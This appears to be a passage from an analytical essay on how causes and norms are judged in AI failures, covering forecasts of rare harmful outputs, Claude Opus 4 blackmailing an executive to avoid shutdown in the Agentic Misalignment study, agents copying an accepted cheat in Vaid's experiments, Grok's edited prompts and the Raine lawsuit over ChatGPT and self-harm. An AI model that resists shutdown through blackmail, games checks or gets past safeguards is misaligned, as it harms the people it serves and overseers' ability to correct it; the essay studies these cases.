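In another experiment, the researchers kept the questions the same and varied the system prompt. They measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose an answer that increased its own power or kept it from being shut down under each of the 100,000 prompts. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 when no prompt in the test set had made the bad answer more likely than the alternative, which is when a forecast is most needed. The questions were multiple choice, and a model that picks a bad option from a list may not act that way in real work.

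This research separates two kinds of rare failure. In the first, a question reliably produces a harmful answer, but almost nobody asks it. In the second, an ordinary question has a tiny chance of producing one. Jones and colleagues found that someone who keeps trying can become almost certain to get harmful information even if no single question works reliably. An investigator can point to an unusual question in the first kind of failure, but in the second, the question, the prompt and the settings may all have been normal, and only the randomly sampled answer was rare.

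The forecasts assume that future questions resemble the test questions. Attackers who adapt to the model and customers who find new uses for it will break that assumption. The researchers checked their forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, because checking them against billions of questions would have cost too much.

A model should not give a harmful reply, however often it does so. The frequency of such replies mainly affects what people could have known beforehand. A developer who sees 100 cases a day can foresee the next one, and the knowledge-based view of causal judgment predicts that people will therefore see the developer as more of a cause.

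### Typical answers and ideal answers

A model's typical answer can be a poor guide to what is typical in the world. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* that a model's responses are partly descriptive, reflecting what is usual, and partly prescriptive, leaning towards an ideal. They took the idea from research on people, including Bear and Knobe's work on what people call normal.

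In an early version of the study, *Exploring Value Biases* (2024), the researchers gave GPT-4 a description of an invented hobby called glubbing. The prompt listed how many hours 100 people had glubbed, with an average of about 45, and gave each person a grade. In one version of the prompt, glubbing was healthy and longer hours earned better grades, while in another, shorter hours did. The model's answers matched the true average when the researchers asked for it. When they asked for the first number that came to mind, its answers moved towards the hours with the best grades, although the question did not mention grades.

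The researchers also asked GPT-4 about everyday quantities, such as hours of television a day. For 24 of 36 quantities, the first number the model gave was on the ideal side of its own estimate of the average. That result is weaker than it looks, because the model's number was between 2 and 6 in 32 of the 36 cases, whatever the question. For the calories a person eats in a day, its answers averaged 3.7, although it had estimated the true average at 2,400. The model's ideal was zero for about half the quantities, such as lies and parking tickets, so a tendency to give small numbers would often look like a drift towards the ideal.

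The glubbing experiment is better evidence, because a bias towards small numbers cannot explain answers that move up in one version and down in the other. According to Sivaprasad and colleagues' summary of the later work, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), answers drifted towards the ideal across a much larger set of cases, covering 500 concepts and 15 models. The drift was stronger in larger models and in those with further training on instructions and human ratings. The models' ideals often differed from people's, and the summary does not establish where those ideals come from.

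The researchers also had GPT-4 act as a doctor and recommend how long patients should take to recover. It chose a shorter time than its own average more often than expected by chance. If a hospital used such a model and a patient went home too early, an investigator who compared the recommendation with the model's others would find nothing unusual. The error would show up only in a comparison with real patients' recovery times.

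Training may narrow a model's answers as well as shift them. The Decoder, a news site, reports on a study of 6,874 pairs of answers in which human raters consistently preferred the more familiar answer. When developers train a model on such ratings, it learns to give typical answers more often. The raters' preference turns a statistical norm into a prescriptive one, because the training rewards an answer for being typical.

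*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces a related fault to instruction tuning. These models may correctly describe how a population varies, but when each request asks for one example, the examples do not vary in that way. An investigator who wants to know how common a condition was might ask a model to write 1,000 questions that pharmacy customers could send, and count how many resemble the one that preceded the failure. The count would mostly reflect the model's tendencies. Real logs are a better source. If there are none, asking the model to estimate the frequency is probably safer than counting its examples.

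### Contrived test prompts

Safety researchers often look for misbehaviour by putting a model in an unusual situation. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models access to the email of fictional companies. In one scenario, the model reads that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs.

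Critics answer that the prompt explains the result. It gave the model a goal, a threat to that goal, a deadline and a secret to exploit, with few alternatives. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that they had limited the model's options and that putting so many important facts together might have steered it. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare such research with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers relied too much on anecdotes and were too quick to see human traits.

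Defenders reply that a model should not blackmail anyone, however strange its situation. This is a claim about proper functioning. Similarly, if an engineer tests a smoke alarm with artificial smoke from a spray can and the alarm stays silent, it has failed the test even though there was no fire.

Both the prompt and the weights were conditions of the blackmail, so the dispute is about which to call the cause. Critics compare the scenario with ordinary office work, where the same model would have behaved well, so the prompt looks abnormal to them. Defenders compare the model with one that would have behaved well in the same scenario. Such models can exist. In Vaid's experiments, almost all the agents running one model cheated after reading a cheat that had been accepted, while none of those running another did. The setting was equally artificial for both models, so its artificiality cannot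 explain the difference.

Some evidence also counts against the idea that models misbehave because a scenario is obviously unreal. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. The criticism predicts more blackmail in the runs that the model judged to be tests, although the model's stated belief may not have driven its behaviour.

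The critics' argument about frequency is stronger. A 96% rate in one scenario does not measure how often a model will blackmail people in real use. Jones and colleagues point out that researchers who search for the prompts most likely to produce a behaviour can find cases too rare to occur in practice. They add that these researchers can also miss behaviours if they search in the wrong place or stop before finding the worst prompt. Jones and colleagues' method starts from a realistic spread of prompts, so it is better suited to estimating frequency.

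A contrived prompt can still come up often enough to matter. A situation that arises once in 10 million conversations arises many times a day for a popular model, and people who want a model to misbehave will write contrived prompts on purpose. The defenders therefore have the better argument about whether blackmail in a test is a fault in the model. But the test doesn't show how soon, or how often, that fault will harm anyone.

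### Where the four senses disagree

In the table, "unclear" means that the developers' documentation gives defaults and advice but no information on how many people use each value. A dash means that the sense does not apply.

| Case | Default? | Common? | Recommended? | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pharmacy's own system prompt | No, requests from a business start with none | Having one is common, but its exact wording is rare | Yes | Yes |
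| OpenAI's wording against unsolicited warnings, in the pharmacy's prompt | No | Unclear | Yes, but for more independent work on tasks | Yes |
| DeepSeek's 2024 chat model writing code at a temperature of 1.0 | Yes | Unclear | No, DeepSeek advised 0.0 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 at a temperature of 0.2 | No | Unclear | No | Yes |
| A model that Roo Code runs at 0.0 | Yes for the tool, often not for the model | Probably, among the tool's users | Yes, by the maker of the tool | Yes |
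| Claude Opus 4.8 at a temperature of 0.2 | No | No, the request fails | No | No |
| A conversation of several hundred messages | — | No, but it may be common among failures | — | Yes |
| A harmful reply that occurs once in 10 million | — | Rare per reply, routine per day | No | No |
| Cheating by an agent in Vaid's study that has read an accepted cheat | — | Yes for one model, no for another | No | No |

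## When a developer, a user or a model breaks a stated policy

A stated policy is a written rule, such as a website's terms of use or a company's requirement to review changes. After an AI failure, a company often explains the harm by saying that somebody broke such a policy. The company usually wrote the policy itself, so it decided in advance what would count as a breach.

### Grok and the unauthorized edit

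In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, kept posting about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt early on May 14 had instructed it to give a specific response on a political topic (VentureBeat, *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*). The company said that the change violated its "internal policies and core values". It did not name anyone, but Newsday (2025) reported that an employee had made the change.

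The norm here is a prescriptive one set by xAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company already required a review of prompt changes, and the person who made this change circumvented that review.

Grok very probably would not have made the posts without the edit. But Grok receives only the text of its prompt, not a record of who approved it, so it would have posted the same things if a manager had approved the same sentence. The missing review therefore mattered only if a reviewer would have rejected the edit.

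Calling the edit the cause also draws attention away from two other conditions. One employee could change a public chatbot's instructions without anyone else's agreement, and the model followed an instruction to push a political message. xAI addressed the first by promising extra checks on employees' changes and starting to publish Grok's prompts so that outsiders could inspect them. Hitchcock and Knobe think that people call something the cause because it is worth changing, but xAI called the edit the cause and changed the process that had allowed it.

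The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February. Two such edits in about three months suggest that the review was easy to avoid, though they do not make such edits common. An investigator who compared the two incidents would probably examine the review before looking at the employee.

### Grok and the company's own instructions

In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. This time the instructions suspected of causing the posts were xAI's own. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had just updated Grok's published instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

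Musk and xAI gave other explanations. Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI later said that a code update on July 7 had accidentally restored "deprecated" (retired) instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours.

xAI also identified three lines in those instructions, which Willison (2025) copied from its statement. The first told Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the last to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said that these lines had led Grok to ignore its core values in some circumstances and to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread.

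The company found the lines through ablations, removing parts of the input and checking whether the behaviour changed. This is the but-for test on the real system, and it is good evidence that the lines made a difference, but not that their retired status did. Somebody at xAI had once written them for Grok to follow, and the line that Czopek quotes was similar in spirit and current. Calling the instructions deprecated makes their return look like the abnormal event and draws attention away from the decision to write them.

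The explanations are compatible, because the failure may have needed the update, the wording and a provocative post from a user. But each implicates different people: whoever changed the code, whoever wrote the instructions, or the users. xAI appealed to its core values in May against an employee who had violated them, and in July to describe what its own instructions had made Grok do. Those values could not have been the only standard the July instructions had to meet, because xAI had written both.

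### "Misuse" in the Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged their son and given him information about methods.

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI also said Adam had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. As a fallback, OpenAI argued in a passage quoted by Futurism that if anything counted as a cause, the harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT".

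These labels rely on different norms:

| Label | Norm | Where the norm comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized use | Prescriptive: the terms of use | OpenAI wrote them |
| Misuse, improper use | Prescriptive: the terms, or a wider idea of proper use | OpenAI, or ordinary opinion |
| Unintended use | Prescriptive: what the product is for | OpenAI, as its designer |
| Unforeseeable use | Closer to statistical: what a developer could have expected | Evidence about users and about what OpenAI knew |

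OpenAI can support most of the labels with its own documents, and only "unforeseeable" requires evidence about what other people do. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* notes that the company cited a policy against using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. heise online's *OpenAI* reports the company's argument that Adam also broke the terms by getting around the safeguards.

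The rule claim also weakens the claim about foreseeability, because companies mostly prohibit what they expect someone to try. The *First Amended Complaint* by Edelson PC, the family's lawyers, quotes a passage from the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec warning that the assistant might cause harm simply by following instructions, with self-harm instructions as an example. Adam died two months later. OpenAI could still argue that it foresaw such requests but not a user who would keep getting past the safeguards. Whether his use was foreseeable then depends on how narrowly someone describes it.

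Both sides also cite counts from the same conversations. According to Carrier Management (2025), OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The family alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, and that no safety system ever ended a conversation or alerted his parents. Both counts could be accurate, but the referrals draw attention to Adam's persistence and the flags to the lack of any intervention.

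### The family's case against the policy itself

The family argues that OpenAI's policy changes were the main fault. According to the complaint, OpenAI's guidelines from 2022 told ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. In May 2024, shortly before releasing GPT-4o, the company replaced them with the first Model Spec, which told the model to give users a space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and dealt with it under a heading about taking extra care in risky situations.

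When a developer relaxes a policy, it changes what counts as a breach. Staying in a conversation about suicide would have broken OpenAI's 2022 guidelines as the family reads them, but it conformed to the 2024 rules. The family therefore judges OpenAI by three standards that the company could not rewrite when it released a new model. The first is the older policy. The second is OpenAI's handling of requests involving copyright, which the family says the model still refused outright. The third is California's test for a defective design, which depends in part on whether the product is as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

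The two sides also differ on what "proper functioning" means. OpenAI says a user got around its safeguards, which treats the harmful replies as a departure from the design. The family alleges that ChatGPT worked as designed and that the design was dangerous. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, responded to OpenAI's answer by saying that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

The complaint acknowledges that the February 2025 rules still told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm, so the alleged replies would have broken both the old policy and the relaxed one. The change therefore matters only if it made such replies more likely, and the complaint's evidence for that is mostly about timing. Edelson PC reports that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, but his use might have grown anyway as his condition worsened. The complaint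 also dates the end of the refusal rule to May 2024 in most places but to February 2025 in one, and the two dates imply different comparisons. A direct test would be to run GPT-4o on the same long conversations under each version of the rules.

The complaint's evidence about testing is stronger. According to the complaint, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 suggests that the company had tested GPT-4o's safeguards one question at a time, and the model had scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions. Its score fell to 73.5% in conversations with several exchanges, which OpenAI permits.

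The case has not resolved which side's norm should apply. Judge Stephen Murphy's February 3 order in San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), coordinated the suit with 11 others. OpenAI had supported coordination and the Raine family had opposed it. The order also paused all twelve suits until a judge was assigned to the coordinated cases. By December 1, 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question was still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would put it outside product liability law. The families also accuse the company of negligence, a claim that does not depend on ChatGPT being a product.

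### Anomalous prompts and simple prompts

OpenAI had appealed to both a statistical and a prescriptive norm before. The New York Times sued it for copyright infringement in December 2023 and attached 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing passages from its articles. OpenAI replied in a January 2024 statement, *OpenAI and journalism*, that this was "not typical or allowed user activity".

OpenAI developed both claims the next month in its motion to dismiss parts of the suit. It called the outputs "highly anomalous results" and said the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get them, using deceptive prompts that broke OpenAI's terms. It added that "normal people" do not use its products this way.

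If only a person who tries thousands of times can extract an article, few readers will use ChatGPT to avoid paying for the newspaper, so rarity affects how much harm the outputs do. It has little bearing on whether the model had memorised the articles. The newspaper's prompts often contained the opening of an article, but a model that continues it word for word for several paragraphs must have retained the rest in some form. Such a prompt tests for memorisation, and its oddness does not invalidate the result. In April 2025 the judge allowed the newspaper's main copyright claims to proceed.

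In a German case, the prompts were neither rare nor against the rules. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. OpenAI argued that users were responsible for the outputs because they wrote the prompts that produced them. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I largely ruled for GEMA and held OpenAI responsible for the outputs. The court reasoned that simple prompts had been enough to produce the lyrics, and that OpenAI had chosen the training data and was answerable for the model's architecture and for what the model had memorised. The judgment was not yet final when the court announced it.

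In both cases, the output required a prompt and a model that had memorised the text. OpenAI could point to an elaborate prompt as abnormal behaviour by the user, but not to a plain request for lyrics, and in that case attention moved to the model. However, the courts applied different laws to different kinds of text, so the contrast does not show that a different prompt alone would have changed either result.

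### When a model breaks an instruction

In Vaid's 2026 experiments, the model broke the rule when agents copied a teammate's accepted cheat against their written instructions. Vaid wrote that rule and put it in the agents' input, unlike OpenAI's terms of use, which are on a website. An instruction in the input is both a standard for judging the model and one of the conditions that produce its behaviour. Its wording, its position and the text around it can all affect what the model does. For example, Vaid's agents copied the cheat less often after reading that an audit had reversed its acceptance.

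If an investigator reports only that "the agent broke its instructions", the report draws attention away from the faulty test and the check that accepted the first cheat, both of which someone built. It also implies that the agent had been given the rule. A company may have a written policy that never reached the model through its training or its prompt, and a model that acts against such a policy has not disobeyed it. The closest human case is a person who unknowingly breaks a rule, and people rate that person as no more of a cause than someone who follows the rule.

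### What the law counts as misuse

European and Californian law both limit how far a company can rely on the fact that someone broke a rule, based on what the company could have foreseen.

Article 3(13) of the EU's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as using a system "in a way that is not in accordance with its intended purpose", but "which may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems", including other AI systems. The provider specifies the intended purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, so it largely decides what counts as misuse. But under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must assess the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of intended use, even if it has prohibited that misuse.

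The reference to other systems matters for agents because an agent may depart from its purpose after reading what another system produced, such as hidden instructions on a web page or a teammate's cheat. The definition covers this if the provider could reasonably have foreseen it. But these duties concern what a provider must plan for, not who caused a particular harm, and a general chatbot is not automatically a high-risk system.

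California's product-misuse defence concerns causation. Under the state's standard jury instruction, CACI No. 1245, the defendant must prove that someone misused or modified the product in a way "so highly extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable", and that the misuse should therefore be considered the "sole cause" of the harm. If misuse was only one of several causes, the jury can consider it when dividing fault between the parties, which may reduce the damages. OpenAI's claim that Adam's use caused the harm "in whole or in part" covers both possibilities.

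Under the jury instruction, the full defence depends on whether the use was extraordinary, not on whether it broke the manufacturer's terms. Suppose the pharmacy's terms forbid customers to ask its chatbot about doses for children, but worried parents ask every night. Each parent breaks a rule, but the questions are not extraordinary, so the full defence would fail. A strange use that no term forbids could satisfy the instruction if the manufacturer had no reason to expect it.

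Foreseeability also differs from frequency, since OpenAI can expect many conversations about suicide even though they are a tiny share of the total. The legal test is therefore closer to the knowledge-based view of causal judgment than to one based on frequency. In another case, OpenAI made an argument about knowledge that did not depend on a broken rule. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company told a federal court in Florida that it could not have known what the man who carried out the 2025 shooting at Florida State University was planning.

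The family in the Raine case must also meet a foreseeability test. According to Edelson PC, a product's design is defective under California law if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. The complaint alleges that Adam's use was reasonably foreseeable. Both sides will therefore need evidence of what OpenAI knew before April 2025, and the terms of use can provide little of it.

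### A rule that everyone breaks

The pharmacy's engineer, who skipped the required review before the overdose advice, might say that everybody skips it. The pen studies suggest that this defense would not help much, because other professors' habits hardly affected how people rated Professor Smith.

In those studies, however, the receptionist was still trying to uphold the rule by sending reminders. Suppose instead that the pharmacy's managers see unreviewed edits every week, praise the engineers for working quickly and never mention the policy. The engineer can then argue that the managers had replaced the written rule with a different one. Pointing to the written policy does not answer this argument, because the engineer is disputing whether that policy was still the prescriptive norm.

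Common practice is not always an excuse, even when no written rule exists. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 American case, two barges sank in a storm after their tugboats missed a radio weather warning. Few tugboats had reliable radios at the time, but the court still held the tugs' owner liable, reasoning that an entire industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, the pharmacy could not defend itself by showing that other pharmacies also skip reviews.

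Widespread rule-breaking also changes which correction would do the most good. In an invented example, the pharmacy's engineers make 100 edits a year and skip the review for 60 of them. One edit in 20 contains a serious error, and a review catches four out of five of these errors.

| Change | Unreviewed edits that would now get a review | Serious errors prevented in a year |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer in this incident always gets a review | 5 | 0.2 |
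| Every engineer always gets a review | 60 | 2.4 |

The engineer's edit is still a condition of this overdose advice, and a review might have prevented it. But the managers' failure to enforce the policy contributed to 12 times as many preventable errors. Calling the engineer the cause may be a fair judgment of their conduct, but it can hide the condition that will probably produce the next failure.

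The same applies to rules for users. If a developer knows that people constantly break one of its terms and does nothing about it, the term is weak evidence that any one breach was abnormal, and even weaker evidence that the breach was unforeseeable.

### A rule unrelated to the harm

In Güver and Kneer's festival experiment, people rated a man as more of a cause of a fire if he had refused to wear a green cap. A company that lists every term a user broke could likewise make the user seem more of a cause of the harm, even if some of those terms had nothing to do with it.

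A rule can be unrelated to a harm in two ways. Obeying it might have made no difference, as with the cap, or might have prevented the harm only by luck, because the rule exists for another purpose. In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner broke a rule that required pens for animals on deck, and a storm washed a man's sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but the rule was meant to stop the spread of disease, so the court held that the man could not rely on it to claim for the drowned sheep.

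Both questions can be asked about the rules in these disputes:

| Rule | Would obeying it have prevented the harm? | Does it exist to prevent this kind of harm? |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's review of prompt changes | Yes, if a reviewer would have rejected the edit | Yes |
| OpenAI's ban on using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm | Disputed: OpenAI points to risk factors from before Adam used ChatGPT | Yes |
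| OpenAI's requirement that users under 18 have a parent's permission | Only if his parents would have refused or supervised him | Partly |
| OpenAI's term against relying on output as the sole source of truth | Probably not | No, it concerns accuracy |

The last rule is the closest to the green cap. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide* notes that OpenAI cited this rule in its answer to the lawsuit. But the family's main complaint is that ChatGPT encouraged and assisted their son, not that he died because he believed a false statement.

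OpenAI's answer also cited the age clause, which is harder to classify. If Adam's parents would have agreed to let him use a homework helper, asking them would have changed nothing. But the family cannot dismiss the clause entirely, because their own claim that OpenAI failed to warn users assumes that informed parents could have prevented or monitored his use. On that assumption, a rule that involves parents has some connection to the harm.

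Adam's breach of the rule does not by itself make him the cause. A rule that requires a parent's permission exists to protect young people from decisions they are not ready to make alone, and their ignoring it is part of the danger it was meant to address. The family also alleges that OpenAI did not verify ages and let minors open accounts without their parents' consent. If so, the company relied on minors to enforce the rule on themselves. The clause is therefore at least as useful for examining how OpenAI enforced it as for judging what Adam did.

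### Policies that conflict

Sometimes every action available to a model breaks some policy. Breaking one is then only weak evidence that the model behaved abnormally.

The family alleges a conflict of this kind in the Model Spec. According to the complaint, the rules told ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm, but also to assume users had good intentions and not to ask them to clarify what they meant. The complaint also describes an "unresolvable contradiction" between staying in a conversation about self-harm and not encouraging self-harm.

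The second pair of rules does not really conflict. A volunteer on a crisis line stays in the conversation, does not encourage self-harm and tells the caller where to get help. A model could do the same, so if ChatGPT encouraged Adam, it broke one rule even though the other did not require it to. The rules may still have been hard to follow together, particularly for a model whose safeguards weakened in long conversations, and that would be a reason to criticise the design.

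The rules on intentions come closer to a real conflict. Someone who asks an ambiguous question might be a novelist or a person in danger. If the model may not ask which, and must assume the best, it will sometimes comply with a request from someone the refusal rule was meant to protect. Even then, it could give a cautious answer safe for both, unless another rule required it to be more helpful.

Ranking the rules can resolve a conflict between them. If the refusal rule takes priority, a model that puts the assumption of good intentions first breaks the higher rule, so its reply is abnormal by the ranking as a whole. xAI also implied a ranking in its account of the July failure, by treating Grok's core values as more important than the instruction to match a user's tone. But a ranking cannot guide the model if the developer never conveys it. If neither Grok's training nor its prompt established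 which to put first, that omission was itself a condition of the failure.

An investigator can test whether the model could have followed all its rules by trying to write a reply that satisfies every one of them. If such a reply exists, the model's actual reply departed from its instructions, and it makes sense to ask why. If none exists, a different choice by the model would only have replaced one breach with another, so it makes more sense to examine the rules and whoever approved them.

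## Whether an investigation should name the abnormal condition

People tend to call the abnormal condition the cause, but that does not show that an investigator should. In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe defend the habit on practical grounds. They do not think that "the cause" means "the best thing to change", or that people consciously look for the best repair when they judge causes. Their claim is that the ordinary way of picking causes is worth having because it usually leads people to something worth changing. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

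1. People use claims about what caused an outcome to decide what to change.
2. Replacing a rare factor with a more usual one is a repair that also works in ordinary situations.
3. Making someone follow a reasonable rule prevents the outcome without making anything good worse.
4. Putting a part of a designed system back where it belongs prevents the outcome without creating new faults.
5. Naming abnormal factors as causes therefore tends to direct people to good repairs.

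### Rare factors and general repairs

Hitchcock and Knobe again illustrate rarity with the reviewer who rejects a paper for its use of "and". A different reviewer would have saved the paper, and so would writing it with almost no "and"s, but avoiding "and" does nothing for papers that go to ordinary reviewers. The same reasoning applies to good outcomes. In the drug vignette, a hospital that wants more patients to get the drug should encourage the attending doctors to approve it, because the pharmacists already sign and their signatures have no effect without the doctors'.

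An investigator of an AI failure has the narrower aim of preventing the next one, and Woodward points out that rarity matters less for prevention. In a forest full of dry leaves, someone who wants to start a fire should bring a match, but someone who wants to prevent one can remove either the leaves or the match, and how common each is gives no reason to prefer one. Defenders of the argument reply that naming the match is never worse, because it is the better answer for anyone who wants a fire and an equally good one for everyone else. But a pharmacy never wants its chatbot to give a wrong dose, so this reply gives it little reason to favor naming the rarer condition.

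Suppose that 60% of the pharmacy's conversations use a prompt with an unreviewed edit like the one in the incident, that 10% contain the odd phrasing, and that the two are independent. The table gives the share of conversations that would produce a wrong dose.

| Repair | Both conditions needed | Either condition enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 64% |
| Eliminate unreviewed edits | 0% | 10% |
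| Eliminate the odd phrasing | 0% | 60% |

Removing either condition works equally well when the failure needs both, but when either is enough, removing the more common one prevents far more wrong doses. Woodward's example is two diseases that are each fatal alone, where preventing the more frequent one saves more lives. An investigator who named the rarer condition in such a case would be recommending the worse repair. Investigators therefore need to find out how the conditions combine before asking which was abnormal.

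Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, derive the preference for rare causes from what a listener needs. A speaker who does not know the listener's plans should name the factor whose change would most often change the outcome. If the wrong dose needs both conditions, switching the phrasing between odd and ordinary would change the result in 60% of the pharmacy's conversations, compared with 10% for the edit, which favours naming the phrasing. But in 54% of conversations, the switch would be from ordinary to odd phrasing and would produce a wrong dose. Switching the phrasing would prevent a wrong dose in only 6% of conversations, the same as for the edit.

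In some simple cases, people also fail to pick out the condition that would be best to repair. Woodward discusses an experiment by Gerstenberg and Icard (2020) in which a ball goes through a gate only if two other balls both get past their blockers. One blocker stops its ball 80% of the time and the other 20%. When both balls were stopped, participants were evenly divided over which blocker to cite. But removing the blocker that usually stops its ball would get the target ball through the gate 80% of the time, compared with 20% for removing the other. A pharmacy would face the same choice of what to repair if a safety alert went out only when two unreliable components both worked.

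### One weakness and many rare inputs

A rare condition can also be hard to change. Lightning is rare, as Woodward notes, but it is not easy to intervene on. The pharmacy also has little control over how worried customers phrase their questions.

Woodward argues against selecting causes by rarity alone, using the example of a malnourished patient who dies of an infection. The infection is rarer than malnutrition, and a coroner will probably write it on the death certificate. But many other infections could also have killed this patient, and strengthening the immune system would protect against all of them. Woodward therefore thinks malnutrition is the better target, and that people who would pick the infection have reason to reconsider.

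A language model with a general weakness is a similar case. Suppose that 200 unusual phrasings can each make the pharmacy's model misread a dose, and that each appears in one question out of 10,000, so that together they appear in 2% of questions. A filter for the phrasing in this incident would remove one two-hundredth of the danger, while a program that checked every dose against the dosage table could remove nearly all of it. If a developer's model answers millions of such questions a day, even the single phrasing appears every day. It then makes sense to repair the model or the software around it, although nothing about the model's weights was unusual that day.

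Hitchcock and Knobe could answer that a model that misreads its users is not functioning properly, so the weights were abnormal after all. That is fair, but it relies on a judgment about what the model is for rather than on frequency.

### Restoring a rule or a design

In the pen vignette, the department could stop the professor from taking pens, or let him continue and make the assistant go without. Both policies would leave a pen for the receptionist, but the second would penalize the assistant, who broke no rule, for the professor's breach. Similarly, the pharmacy could enforce its review rule, or it could replace free text with a menu of approved questions, which would inconvenience every customer. The argument for naming the rule-breaker works well in these cases.

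Naming the breach of the review rule as the cause works because the rule is a good one. Hitchcock and Knobe make the same assumption in their pen example, where they call the department's policy reasonable. Suppose instead that the pharmacy's terms require customers to confirm every chatbot answer with a doctor. Hardly anyone would comply, and a customer who did would have little use for the chatbot. An investigator who named the customer's failure to call a doctor as the cause would be recommending that the pharmacy enforce a rule that defeats the chatbot's purpose.

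The main difficulty with letting companies' policies settle which condition was abnormal is that whoever writes a policy partly decides what an investigator will later find abnormal. A company that wrote enough rules for its users could find a breach behind almost any failure. Hitchcock and Knobe could reply that only reasonable rules support the argument, but then someone besides the company that wrote a rule should also judge whether it is reasonable.

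Hitchcock and Knobe return to the machine with the misplaced red wire to discuss norms of proper functioning. An electrician could leave that wire where it is and move the black one. But the black wire may not be able to carry the same current, and electricians working on different parts of the machine would have to coordinate. If they follow the original design, they don't need to coordinate or understand how the machine works.

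The close equivalent in software engineering is a rollback, which restores an earlier version of a system. OpenAI rolled back its April 2025 update to GPT-4o after the model began to flatter users. A rollback can work even when nobody knows which of several changes caused the harm, so it is a strong case for returning to the design.

The argument fails if the design was at fault, as the Raine family alleges of ChatGPT. It is also harder to apply to a model's weights than to its prompt or settings. Engineers write the prompt and can restore an earlier version, but no one designed the weights by hand. If the model has never handled a certain phrasing correctly, there is no earlier working version to restore, and retraining it may change other behaviour.

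Hitchcock and Knobe concede that people who apply the ordinary criteria perfectly will still sometimes miss the best repair, but they think it is enough that the criteria generally point in the right direction. That is a good defence of how people judge causes in conversation, where they have little time and few facts. Investigators have more of both, so they can compare the repairs directly. Hitchcock and Knobe mention the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's proposal to treat as the cause of a harm whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. An investigator can work out who that was without calling them "the cause".

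### Where investigators stop looking

Every condition results from earlier ones, so an investigator has to stop somewhere. Rasmussen, in *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, argues that what analysts identify as the cause of an accident depends on a "pragmatic stop-rule". They tend to stop when they reach a familiar kind of deviation, or one they know how to remedy. In an article on human error, Rasmussen observes that inquiries typically settle on a mistake by somebody directly involved, such as a pilot or train driver. Organisations then put great effort into training and safety campaigns.

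An inquiry at the pharmacy could easily stop at the engineer who skipped the review, because that fault is recognisable and has an obvious remedy. The software made this possible by letting an engineer change a medical chatbot's instructions without anybody's approval. That condition was there every day, so it is less noticeable, but it is probably the better one to change.

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker goes further and rejects the whole idea of a root or primary cause. In *The Field Guide*, his handbook for investigators, he argues that accidents need several factors, each necessary and only jointly sufficient. He also warns against the "bad apple theory", the belief that an organisation can fix its problems by getting rid of a few unreliable people. He thinks people fall back on this belief when a failure surprises them.

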